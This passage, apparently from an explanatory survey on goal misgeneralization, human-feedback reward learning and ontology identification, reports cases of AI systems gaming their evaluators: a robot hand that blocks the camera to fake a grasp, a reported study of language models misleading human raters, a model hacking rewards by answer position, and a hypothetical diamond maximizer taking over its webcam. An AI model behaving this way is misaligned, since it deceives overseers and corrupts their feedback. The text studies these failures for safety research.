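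Agents often kept earlier goals after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. Agents whose training covered more features pursued a wider range of objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, while its preference for the new feature stayed weak. Compared with an agent trained only on a red cross, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red objects more strongly and crosses much less. This makes sense, because an agent that already heads for red objects has less to learn when the goal becomes a red cross. In some cases like this, the agent's reward didn't drop when the goal changed. The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong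 effect otherwise.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The method describes each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entry is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The ten numbers that stand for what the agent has learned form another list, *w*. The value of an object to the agent is

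*v* = φ · *Sw*,

where *S* is a 10×10 table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the maze contains only that object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

*p* = exp(*v*) / (1 + exp(*v*)).

To simulate training on a goal, the method repeatedly adjusts *w* in the direction that most increases

*p* + τ*h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

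The term *p* represents the reward. The function *h* is largest when *p* is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Each adjustment is proportional to 1 − τ*v*, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, learning stops at a value of 1.43, and the agent then reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

The simulation starts a second stage of training from the *w* that the first stage produced, so earlier goals can persist. In a test maze with objects *A* and *B*, the probabilities of reaching *A*, *B* or neither are proportional to exp(*v*_A), exp(*v*_B) and 1.

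The table *S*, the number τ and the starting value of *w* are fitted to the data. An outer loop simulates the training histories and adjusts these settings to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and real choices, the same measure of mismatch that AligNet used. All 298 agents share the same 57 settings.

Suppose *w* starts at zero and training on a goal with features φ_g runs to completion. The value of another object, with features φ′, is then

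*v*′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · *SS*ᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · *SS*ᵀφ_g).

The table *SS*ᵀ therefore measures the similarity between features, and training on a goal raises the value of other objects in proportion to their similarity to that goal. A second stage of training adds value in the same way, but only enough to bring the new goal's value up to 1/τ.

The next table applies this calculation to Brown and Young's fitted similarities and gives the value of each of three test objects as a percentage of a fully trained goal's value. Each test object shares at most one feature with each goal, so its value shows how much that feature counts.

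| Training | Blue cross | Blue diamond | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63 | −8 | 25 |
| Red diamond | −16 | 42 | 47 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 20 | 37 | 62 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 51 | 21 | 58 |

The calculation reproduces the main patterns in the agents' behaviour. Shape counts for more than colour after training on the red cross, but colour counts for slightly more after training on the red diamond. Training on the red diamond first cuts the value of the blue cross from 63 to 20, because the red cross already has 42% of its final value when the second stage begins. With the order reversed, the blue cross keeps a value of 51.

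Brown and Young compared the full method with versions that each left something out. The table shows the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices, so lower numbers are better. For the last column, they fitted the settings to agents with one stage of training, then used them to predict the choices of agents with two stages.

| Version | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
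|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices and found that 0.125 is the best possible result for any method that adds up separate values for features. The full method closes 89% of the gap between assigning equal probabilities and reaching this limit. It identified the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Ignoring all stages before the last worsened the results much more than ignoring their order, so either order accounts for only a small part of the total effect or the method doesn't yet capture it well.

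### Which shapes the network treats as alike

The fitted similarities also suggest that the network groups these shapes by whether they are filled in, while a person would probably group them by outline. In Brown and Young's fitted table, the hollow diamond has a similarity of 0.73 to the ring but almost exactly zero to the diamond. The filled circle has a similarity of 1.28 to the diamond but only 0.25 to the ring. The network may group them this way because it receives each shape as a picture only 16 pixels wide.

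If this is right, an agent trained to "go to diamonds" would carry that goal over to filled circles better than to hollow diamonds. The agent had different preferences for all these shapes, so it had enough information to tell them apart. It differs from people in which objects it treats as similar, as in the odd-one-out test, but here the difference affects what the agent pursues.

The pattern deserves some caution because each training history produced only one agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the random seed alone can change a preference. Brown and Young argue that using so many related histories serves a similar purpose to repeating the runs. They also used only one type of network and one learning algorithm, and they assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption suits objects that combine a colour and a shape, but would fail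 for a goal such as "red crosses but not blue ones".

### Training for minimax regret

If designers know which features coincide in training, they can add examples that have one feature without the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for finding such examples automatically.

In one game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. When the cheese is there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same behaviour, so only a maze with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish them. The agent's regret in a maze is the best achievable score minus its own score. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of mazes. Minimax regret training has an adversary select the mazes where regret is highest and trains the agent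 on those, so a mouse that ignores the cheese will encounter more and more mazes where it misses the reward as a result.

One of the paper's theorems shows how ordinary training can fail. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, a share α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, and training finds some behaviour within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce an agent that always pursues the proxy, because doing so loses at most 1 point in a share α of the mazes. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores within 0.01 of the best average. If a share β of the mazes in later use distinguish the goals, and pursuing the proxy loses more than *C* points in each, the average loss there exceeds β*C*. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible; whether it happens depends on what the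 network learns most easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for any training environment that cannot tell two goals apart.

The other theorem is that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best on any mix of mazes. An agent that observes the whole maze can in principle play every maze perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The adversary could have chosen the mix that the agent later meets, so the agent's regret on that mix cannot exceed ε. Conversely, any agent that is within ε of the best on every mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

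Real training only approximates this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two approximations. Both store and replay mazes with high estimated regret, and one of them, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of those mazes. They used three games. The first had cheese in the corner, the second had cheese that usually lay on a dish, and the third had keys that open chests, with a reward only for opening chests. The usual levels of the third game had 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a misdirected agent would tend to collect keys it doesn't need.

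Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing levels to produce the right goal in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL succeeded in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000, provided it could calculate the best possible score for each level exactly. When distinguishing levels were very rare in the dish game, most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than ordinary training did even after 1.5 billion.

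The dish game also directly tests salience. The mouse received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. When the researchers reduced the dish to one grid, every training method became fairly resistant to the wrong goal, even with few levels that distinguished the two goals. Adding grids made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce a mouse that sought the dish, but regret-based training was largely unaffected. The extra grids contained no new information and the reward was the same, so the format of the input alone changed which goal the agent learned under ordinary training.

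The method has requirements that may be hard to meet outside a game. It needs a correct reward in the rare levels where the learned goal and the intended one differ. If a labeller marked every red fruit as ripe, a "pick red" robot would have no regret on hard red fruit, so the adversary would not favour those cases. The adversary must also be able to reach such levels. When the training mix contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

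Regret is also difficult to estimate. When regret wasn't calculated exactly, the methods used the best score so far in place of the best possible score. High scores rarely occurred by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret there, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. Minimising regret is still better than training on the levels with the lowest scores. When agents were trained that way in the corner game, about 80% of the selected levels in most runs were impossible to solve, and the agents learned almost nothing.

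The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot perceive everything relevant. The robot that sees only colour will have some regret over red fruit however it is trained. An adversary can keep presenting that fruit, which leaves the robot with no incentive to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by adding a term to their bound. The term is the unavoidable regret in the worst case minus the unavoidable regret in actual use. They suggest that a refined version of minimax regret could keep smaller regrets from being neglected.

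### From mazes to larger systems

These agents have small networks and are trained in toy mazes, and for some of them the right goal isn't clear. CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but nobody decided in advance, or specified for Brown and Young's agents, whether a red cross was a goal because it was red or because it was a cross. An agent that prefers blue crosses to red diamonds has therefore made a mistake only if its designer meant "crosses", so Brown and Young mostly write of goal generalisation instead of misgeneralisation.

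Robots that follow spoken or written instructions provide a better test, because the instruction states the intended task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three such models, trained on more than a million robot recordings, consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The scene looked like the training recordings in which robots picked up cans. The researchers also trained a real robot on two tasks, with the camera in a different position for each. When they gave it the instruction for the second task with the camera in the first position, it did the first task.

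They trace this to the way researchers assemble robot data. Each laboratory records a few tasks from a few viewpoints, so the viewpoint reveals the task. Consider two collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each, tasks and viewpoints vary independently. Over the combined data, the association between task and viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (*D* + 4),

where *D* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, *D* is 0 and the association is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, *D* is 8 and the association falls to one third. More recordings of the same few scenes would not reduce it.

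The choice of model, as well as the training data, can affect which cue a robot follows. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Some models followed the viewpoint and ignored the instruction. The small model SmolVLA never did, although larger ones did. But when SmolVLA was built on a different vision-language model, the one with the best average benchmark scores of those tested, it often followed the viewpoint. General ability was therefore a poor predictor of which cue a robot would use, much as equally capable maze agents had different preferences when trained from different random seeds.

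Gerigk and colleagues found that the viewpoint influenced the planned action in the early layers of the networks they examined, and that the models differed in how far the instruction corrected this later. To strengthen the instruction's influence, they added a classifier that predicts the task from the image alone, and trained the visual part of the network to make this prediction difficult. The visual signal keeps shifting during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable cue. This often eliminated the shortcut, both in simulation and on real robots. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a different remedy, which raised the success rate on a test with altered scenes by 11.4 percentage points, to 69.1%.

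Most of these robots learn by imitating demonstrations, not from a reward, so their errors resemble goal misgeneralization but are not strict examples of it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that learned from a reward. The correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position, as the CoinRun agent had learned to go to the end of the level.

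Brown and Young hope to extend their method to the most capable AI systems, which also go through several stages of training. The maze results suggest checking whether goals from an early stage survive a later one, especially when the two stages reward something in common. Predicting the outcome would be much harder than in a maze. Brown and Young chose the ten features themselves and knew which ones each object had, but nobody has a comparable list of the features that a large model's goals might be attached to.

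## Feedback and behaviour that reflect what a person perceives

Brown and Young's agents got their rewards from a program that had an exact record of each maze. Other systems learn from people's approval, corrections or demonstrations, which depend on how those people perceive the situation. Someone who wants the right thing may approve of a failure that looks like a success, or choose a worse option because they don't know about a better one. A system that doesn't account for this will treat the person's errors as evidence of what they value.

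### The robot hand

OpenAI and DeepMind encountered false approval in 2017, while training simulated robots and game-playing agents from human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which an evaluator watches two short video clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. An algorithm finds the reward function that best explains the evaluator's choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The evaluator then compares further pairs about which the system is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. Developers have since used variants of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

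*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post on later research into the problem, describes a task in which a robot hand had to grasp a ball while evaluators watched from only one angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball. From the evaluators' angle, this looked the same as a grasp, so they rewarded it, though they would have valued the two differently if they could have told them apart. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

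Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite similar failures with simulated evaluators. In one case, the evaluator knew that an agent had reached a goal but not whether it was the good goal, a diamond, or the bad one, a ghost. The agent learned to approach the ghost. They also cite an experiment in which language models misled human evaluators about the quality of the models' answers and programs. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* disputes that result and attributes much of it to major bugs in the training setup. Its reviewers fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claims, although they don't question that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

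### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs. If a system knows that the evaluator thinks the hand grasped the ball, it can treat the evaluator's approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good, even if the hand did not grasp it.

In their model, a person judges behaviour by a set of features. Let λᵢ(ξ) be how strongly feature *i* is present in a trajectory ξ, which is the full record of what happened, and let *R*ᵢ be how much the person values that feature. The value of the trajectory is

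*G*(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ)*R*ᵢ.

The person doesn't have direct access to λ. They receive an observation *o*, such as a video, and believe that feature *i* is present to the extent εᵢ(*o*). Their feedback is therefore

*F*(*o*) = Σ εᵢ(*o*)*R*ᵢ.

Both sums contain the same rewards, so feedback can be good evidence of what a person values even when the person is wrong about what happened. People can make such errors even when nothing is hidden from view. Someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

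Suppose the robot-hand evaluator uses two features, "grasped" and "in front", with true rewards of 1 and 0.

| What happened | Camera | What the evaluator believes | Feedback | What follows if the system knows the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps ball | Front | Grasped | 1 | Reward for "grasped" is 1 |
| Hand is in front of ball | Front | Grasped | 1 | Reward for "grasped" is 1 |
| Hand is in front of ball | Side | In front | 0 | Reward for "in front" is 0 |

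A system that attributes feedback to what actually happened will infer from the second row that being in front of the ball is worth 1, as much as grasping it. A system that accounts for the evaluator's belief avoids this mistake, but it can't determine the reward for "in front" from the front camera alone, because rewards of 0, 1 and −5 would all produce the same feedback. It can determine the reward from feedback based on the side view.

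The same reasoning applies to the labeller who marked every red fruit as ripe. If the system knows that this person judges ripeness by colour, it can infer even from the wrong labels that the person values ripe fruit, but the problem of ontology identification remains.

### When feedback is enough

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the value of any possible trajectory. This holds, in particular, if the features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the beliefs that the observations produce. If λ(ξ) = Σ *c*ⱼε(*o*ⱼ) for some weights *c*ⱼ, then

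*G*(ξ) = Σ *c*ⱼ*F*(*o*ⱼ),

so the system can calculate a trajectory's value from feedback on other observations.

No observation has to show the trajectory clearly. Suppose there is no side camera, only an oblique one that leaves the evaluator undecided, with a belief of ½ in each feature and feedback of ½. Writing the features as (grasped, in front), the fake grasp is

(0, 1) = 2 × (½, ½) − (1, 0),

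so its value is 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, which is correct. The observations can also be simulations that researchers make to learn the person's opinion of a particular situation.

The calculation depends on the system knowing the beliefs accurately. Suppose the system assumes that the oblique view produces a belief of (0.9, 0.1). The fake grasp is then 10 times this belief minus 9 times (1, 0). If the evaluator is actually certain that the hand grasped the ball, the feedback is 1 and the system calculates a value of 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 1 for the fake grasp. An error of 0.1 in the assumed belief makes the fake grasp appear as good as a real one. Views that produce nearly identical beliefs are therefore risky to rely on, even if the model is complete.

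### Translating between ontologies

Nobody has a full list of the features a person uses to judge behaviour, so Lang and Forré also consider models that use different features. Such a model covers the true model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They prove that a complete model that covers the true one can replace it when a system infers values from feedback.

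Coverage is provably equivalent to the existence of a linear translation from the model's features to the person's. The same matrix Φ has to translate both what happens and what the person believes. If λ′ and ε′ are the features and beliefs in the model's terms, then λ(ξ) = Φλ′(ξ) and ε(*o*) = Φε′(*o*). Setting the rewards in the model's terms to *R*′ = Φᵀ*R* then gives the same values and feedback as *R*. The system doesn't need to know Φ, because it can infer *R*′ directly from the feedback.

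Suppose the model of the robot hand has three features: the left finger presses on the ball, the right finger presses on the ball, and the hand is between the camera and the ball. If "grasped" is half the sum of the first two features and "in front" is the third, then rewards of ½, ½ and 0 for the three features reproduce the person's values. A linear translation has to treat a ball pressed by only one finger as half grasped. If the person wouldn't call that ball grasped at all, the model needs another feature, such as "both fingers press at once".

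Adding features makes coverage easier but completeness harder. In the three-feature model, the front view produces the belief (1, 1, 0) and the side view produces (0, 0, 1). Feedback from these views shows that the rewards for the two fingers add up to 1, but not how to divide them. They could be ½ and ½, or 0.9 and 0.1, so the value of a touch with only the left finger is unknown. A safe assumption about the person can make up for the missing feedback. If the person doesn't care which finger is which, both rewards must be ½. Lang and Forré analyse such a case, in which both the person's features and the model's rewards ignore a symmetry of the environment.

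For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large pretrained network. Sparse autoencoders already linearly translate language models' internal states into features that people can interpret, which gives some reason to hope that a linear translation into a person's concepts exists. Part of such a system would predict what an observer believes, as a human simulator does, but would use the prediction to interpret feedback rather than to answer questions. Their work is theoretical and does not test the proposal on people or trained agents.

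### The walker and the two cafés

People's actions can mislead a system in a similar way. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers from a person's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Standard methods assume that the person knows how the world works and plans well, apart from random errors.

Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She likes a small bakery much better than a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise that the building is open, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. A system that assumes she knows the building is open will conclude that she prefers fast food.

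The standard method calculates the probability of each possible reward *R* given the observed route ζ:

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) *P*(*R*).

Rane and colleagues add the person's construal, or simplified picture of the situation, which they represent as a set of believed rules, *T̃*, for what each action leads to. In Alice's construal, walking into the wall of the unlocked building leads nowhere. The system then infers the reward and the construal together:

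*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*).

Suppose the system watches Alice on three maps. On two of them the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third the bakery is on the street and she goes there. Assume that, with a probability of 95%, she heads for the best place that seems reachable, and that all four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at the start.

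| Prefers | Knows that buildings are open | Probability of the three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

The standard method uses only the two rows in which she knows that buildings are open, and gives a 5% probability that she prefers the bakery. Joint inference uses all four rows and gives a 90.5% probability that she prefers the bakery and a 95% probability that she doesn't know about the open buildings.

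Rane and colleagues use an earlier theorem to limit how much a system can lose by ignoring construals. Consider one policy learned with the construal and another learned without it. On the true task, their values differ by at most

γ *R*ₘₐₓ *D* / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount rate, which determines how much future rewards count, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. *D* measures the largest mismatch between the true and believed consequences of any action. It is found by adding up the differences in the probabilities of all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

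The researchers call this bound tight and infer that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. For the café example, it is too loose to be useful. If someone believes an open door is locked, *D* = 2, and with γ = 0.9 and *R*ₘₐₓ = 1 the bound is 180. But total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. The bound is informative only when *D* is below about 0.22. Even then, it only limits the loss and doesn't show that a large loss will occur, so the simulations provide better evidence.

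### Three grid worlds and 100 participants

In these simulations, four walkers each crossed three grid worlds, making 12 routes. Each world had a pink goal, a yellow goal and dark blue blocks, some with light blue squares that a walker could pass through. The walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they knew about the passages, with one walker for each combination.

When the walker knew about the passages, the standard method and joint inference did equally well. The hardest case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the passages, and so reached it in only one of the three worlds. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while joint inference correctly identified pink.

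Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the passages and which goal the walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of joint inference and at 0.76 with those of the standard method, but each correlation is based on only four data points.

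The results show that people can take another person's ignorance into account, but not that they would do so without a prompt. The instructions told participants that the passages were hard to see, and that each walker would choose the preferred goal if it seemed accessible. Even so, in the hardest case, 30% of participants made the same mistake as the standard method. The researchers also built the two possible construals into their model by hand, and acknowledge that this would not be enough in the real world, where a person could overlook countless things.

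### Testing whether beliefs change feedback

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested the link between beliefs and feedback in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them university students. Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They all had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. They then gave feedback by choosing between routes, dragging points to correct routes, and placing obstacles that interrupted a route and forced a new plan.

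The researchers scored how closely the feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. Reading that the ground was stable lowered this score by about one standard deviation. Participants' ratings of how likely Elfie was to slip accounted for a little under half of the effect. The rest may partly reflect the limits of a single five-point rating, or participants doing what they thought the instructions called for, although the researchers tried to prevent the latter by describing the ground without recommending a route.

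The trial found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem. The participants never saw Elfie walk, and watching might have corrected some of their false beliefs. But as Shaheen and colleagues point out, someone who thinks a shortcut is dangerous may stop an agent from ever trying it.

Feedback also depends on what people believe about the agent. For example, someone might prefer that a robot take a short route along a cliff only if they believe it steers well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with human participants in which beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected which behaviour people preferred, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In separate simulations, it was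 often a mistake for evaluators to assume that the agent would act optimally.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, applied construals to driving. Here, a construal is the set of objects a driver attends to. Its score is the value that the driver's plan, made using only those objects, would have in the real situation, minus one point per object for mental effort. The probability of each construal is proportional to the exponential of its score.

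Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Each set of cars the driver could attend to is scored by the value of the resulting plan, minus one point per car. If attending to the two moving cars leads to a plan worth 90, the score is 88. Also attending to the parked car doesn't improve the plan, so the score falls to 87. Attending only to the car ahead risks a crash, so that plan might be worth 40 and score 39. The driver will then attend to just the two moving cars 73% of the time. Biases add or subtract points. If the parked car is an eye-catching red sports car that adds 2 points, attending to all three cars scores 89, and the driver will do that 73% of the time instead.

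Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a standard method could explain such behaviour by assuming an unusual reward. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, and let the method add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones and adjust the driver's discount rate and the randomness of the driver's actions. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver used two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted driver used the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The preferences they tried could not reproduce the behaviour caused by overlooking ice, which suggests that a system can sometimes distinguish ignorance from preference using behaviour alone.

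The researchers also estimated the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers. They did this well for ice and cones, but less accurately for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the benefit of attending to it usually outweighed any bias, so the bias had little effect on behaviour. The method also worked in simulated traffic based on recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver.

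All the drivers were simulated, and the method was given the reward they were pursuing. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work, so their results show that construals can be scaled up to traffic, but not that a system could learn an unknown goal in that setting.

### What both remedies require

Lang and Forré take the person's beliefs as given and solve for the rewards, while Rane and colleagues infer both but choose from a short list of possible beliefs. Both approaches can lack the evidence they need. If the bakery were in a courtyard on every map, Alice's choices would fit ignorance and a taste for fast food equally well, however many times the system watched her. Like the side camera, the map with the bakery on the street shows what the person wants when the mistaken belief no longer matters.

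Both approaches also need a model of human perception, and a wrong model can introduce new errors. A system that assumes Alice is always unaware of open buildings would attribute her choice of fast food to ignorance even when she prefers it. Lang and Forré's notion of coverage relaxes this requirement by letting the model's features differ from the person's, but the model must still correctly predict what the person believes about each observation.

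*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model. The training data consist of people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, so the network can learn to allow for common mistakes. The data, instead of a model, must then cover the misperceptions that will matter later, and somebody has to know what the people in the examples wanted.

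It is often simpler to improve what the person perceives, as OpenAI did with the white lines. In the two-feature model, the lines change the evaluator's belief about a fake grasp from "grasped" to "in front", so even a system that assumes all feedback is correct learns the right reward. But OpenAI could add the lines only because somebody had noticed the problem.

A robot can also tell people what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a study of this approach in which 12 participants demonstrated how a robot arm should move near a laptop. They understood the prompt "the robot is uncertain about distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance, so they moved the arm closer to the laptop than they had without the prompt. Others kept the arm as far away as they could.

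## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal attached when the model of the world changes

A system that infers what people want can still lose track of it later if further learning changes the system's categories. A goal stated in the old categories may then no longer apply to anything in the new ones. This situation is called an ontological crisis, a name that comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), credits de Blanc's paper with first defining the problem. The standard thought experiment, about a machine that makes diamonds, appears in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's online project Arbital.

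### Two unknowns behind a precise definition

The diamond maximizer's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital chose this goal because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the definition doesn't have to capture anything as complicated as happiness. The machine also has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself, which sets aside several other difficulties.

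The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may themselves be made of something else. Even if the programmers know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know which parts of the machine's model of the world represent diamonds.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, illustrates the second difficulty. It considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sensory input, and gives most weight to those that have predicted well. If AIXI has a webcam, its programmers can interpret each program's output, which is a prediction of the webcam's signal, but not its internal workings. A program might model every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

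The programmers could instead define the goal in terms of the webcam's signal. As de Blanc notes, such a goal would survive any change of model, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. But the goal would then be about pictures rather than diamonds. According to Arbital, the machine would probably build a device that takes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. OpenAI's robot hand did something similar when it moved in front of the ball, so that it appeared to grasp the ball without doing so.

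### A universe of classical atoms

Suppose instead that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and that they build a machine that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers can apply this definition directly to any future the machine considers.

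Then experiments reveal nuclei. The machine can't switch to nuclear physics, because none of its hypotheses include it. According to Arbital, the simplest explanation left to it is a universe of classical atoms that contains an enormous computer. This computer simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict what it would actually do.

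Letting the machine consider nuclear universes would not be enough to fix this. The rule counts type-6 objects, and a universe of protons, neutrons and electrons has none, so the count there is zero whatever the machine does. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 999,999 in a million to the nuclear universe and one in a million to the giant computer. Turning a real mountain into diamond scores zero under either hypothesis. An action that would create a single diamond outside the supposed computer has an expected score of one millionth, so the machine prefers it.

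The general reason is that the machine ranks an action *a* by

Σ *P*(*h*) *U*(*h*, *a*),

the sum over all hypotheses *h* of their probability times the amount of diamond. A hypothesis under which every action yields the same amount adds the same number to every total. It therefore has no more influence on the choice than a hypothesis with zero probability.

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula. Writing today's physics into the goal would avoid this particular failure, but only as long as today's physics holds up.

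### New categories without new physics

A real machine could not model the world atom by atom. It would need a model with several levels, representing wings when it reasons about aerodynamics and atoms when it reasons about chemistry. According to Arbital, the problem is therefore likely to start long before the machine discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

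Vision systems already change in this way, because more training can alter how a system divides up its input while the world and the camera stay the same. Suppose a fruit-picking robot sorts fruit into categories 1 and 2. Its designers notice that category 1 matches what they call ripe, so they set the robot's reward to 1 for each fruit in category 1 and 0 for each in category 2. After further training, the robot sorts fruit into four categories. The designers run the old and new versions on the same 500 fruits and give each new category the average reward its members earned under the old categories.

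| New category | Formerly in category 1 | Formerly in category 2 | Reward carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and sweet | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Starting to ferment | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Pale variety | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Hard and sour | 0 | 160 | 0 |

If the designers skip this step and leave the reward attached to the number 1, it will go to whichever new category has that number. With the step, the robot still picks sweet fruit and leaves sour fruit, but two rows remain doubtful because the new system makes distinctions that the old one did not. The old system could not tell fermenting fruit from sweet fruit, so the old reward doesn't show whether the designers want fermenting fruit. A cider maker might want it, though a grocer would not. The pale fruits get half a reward each because the old system sorted them inconsistently, even if they are all ripe.

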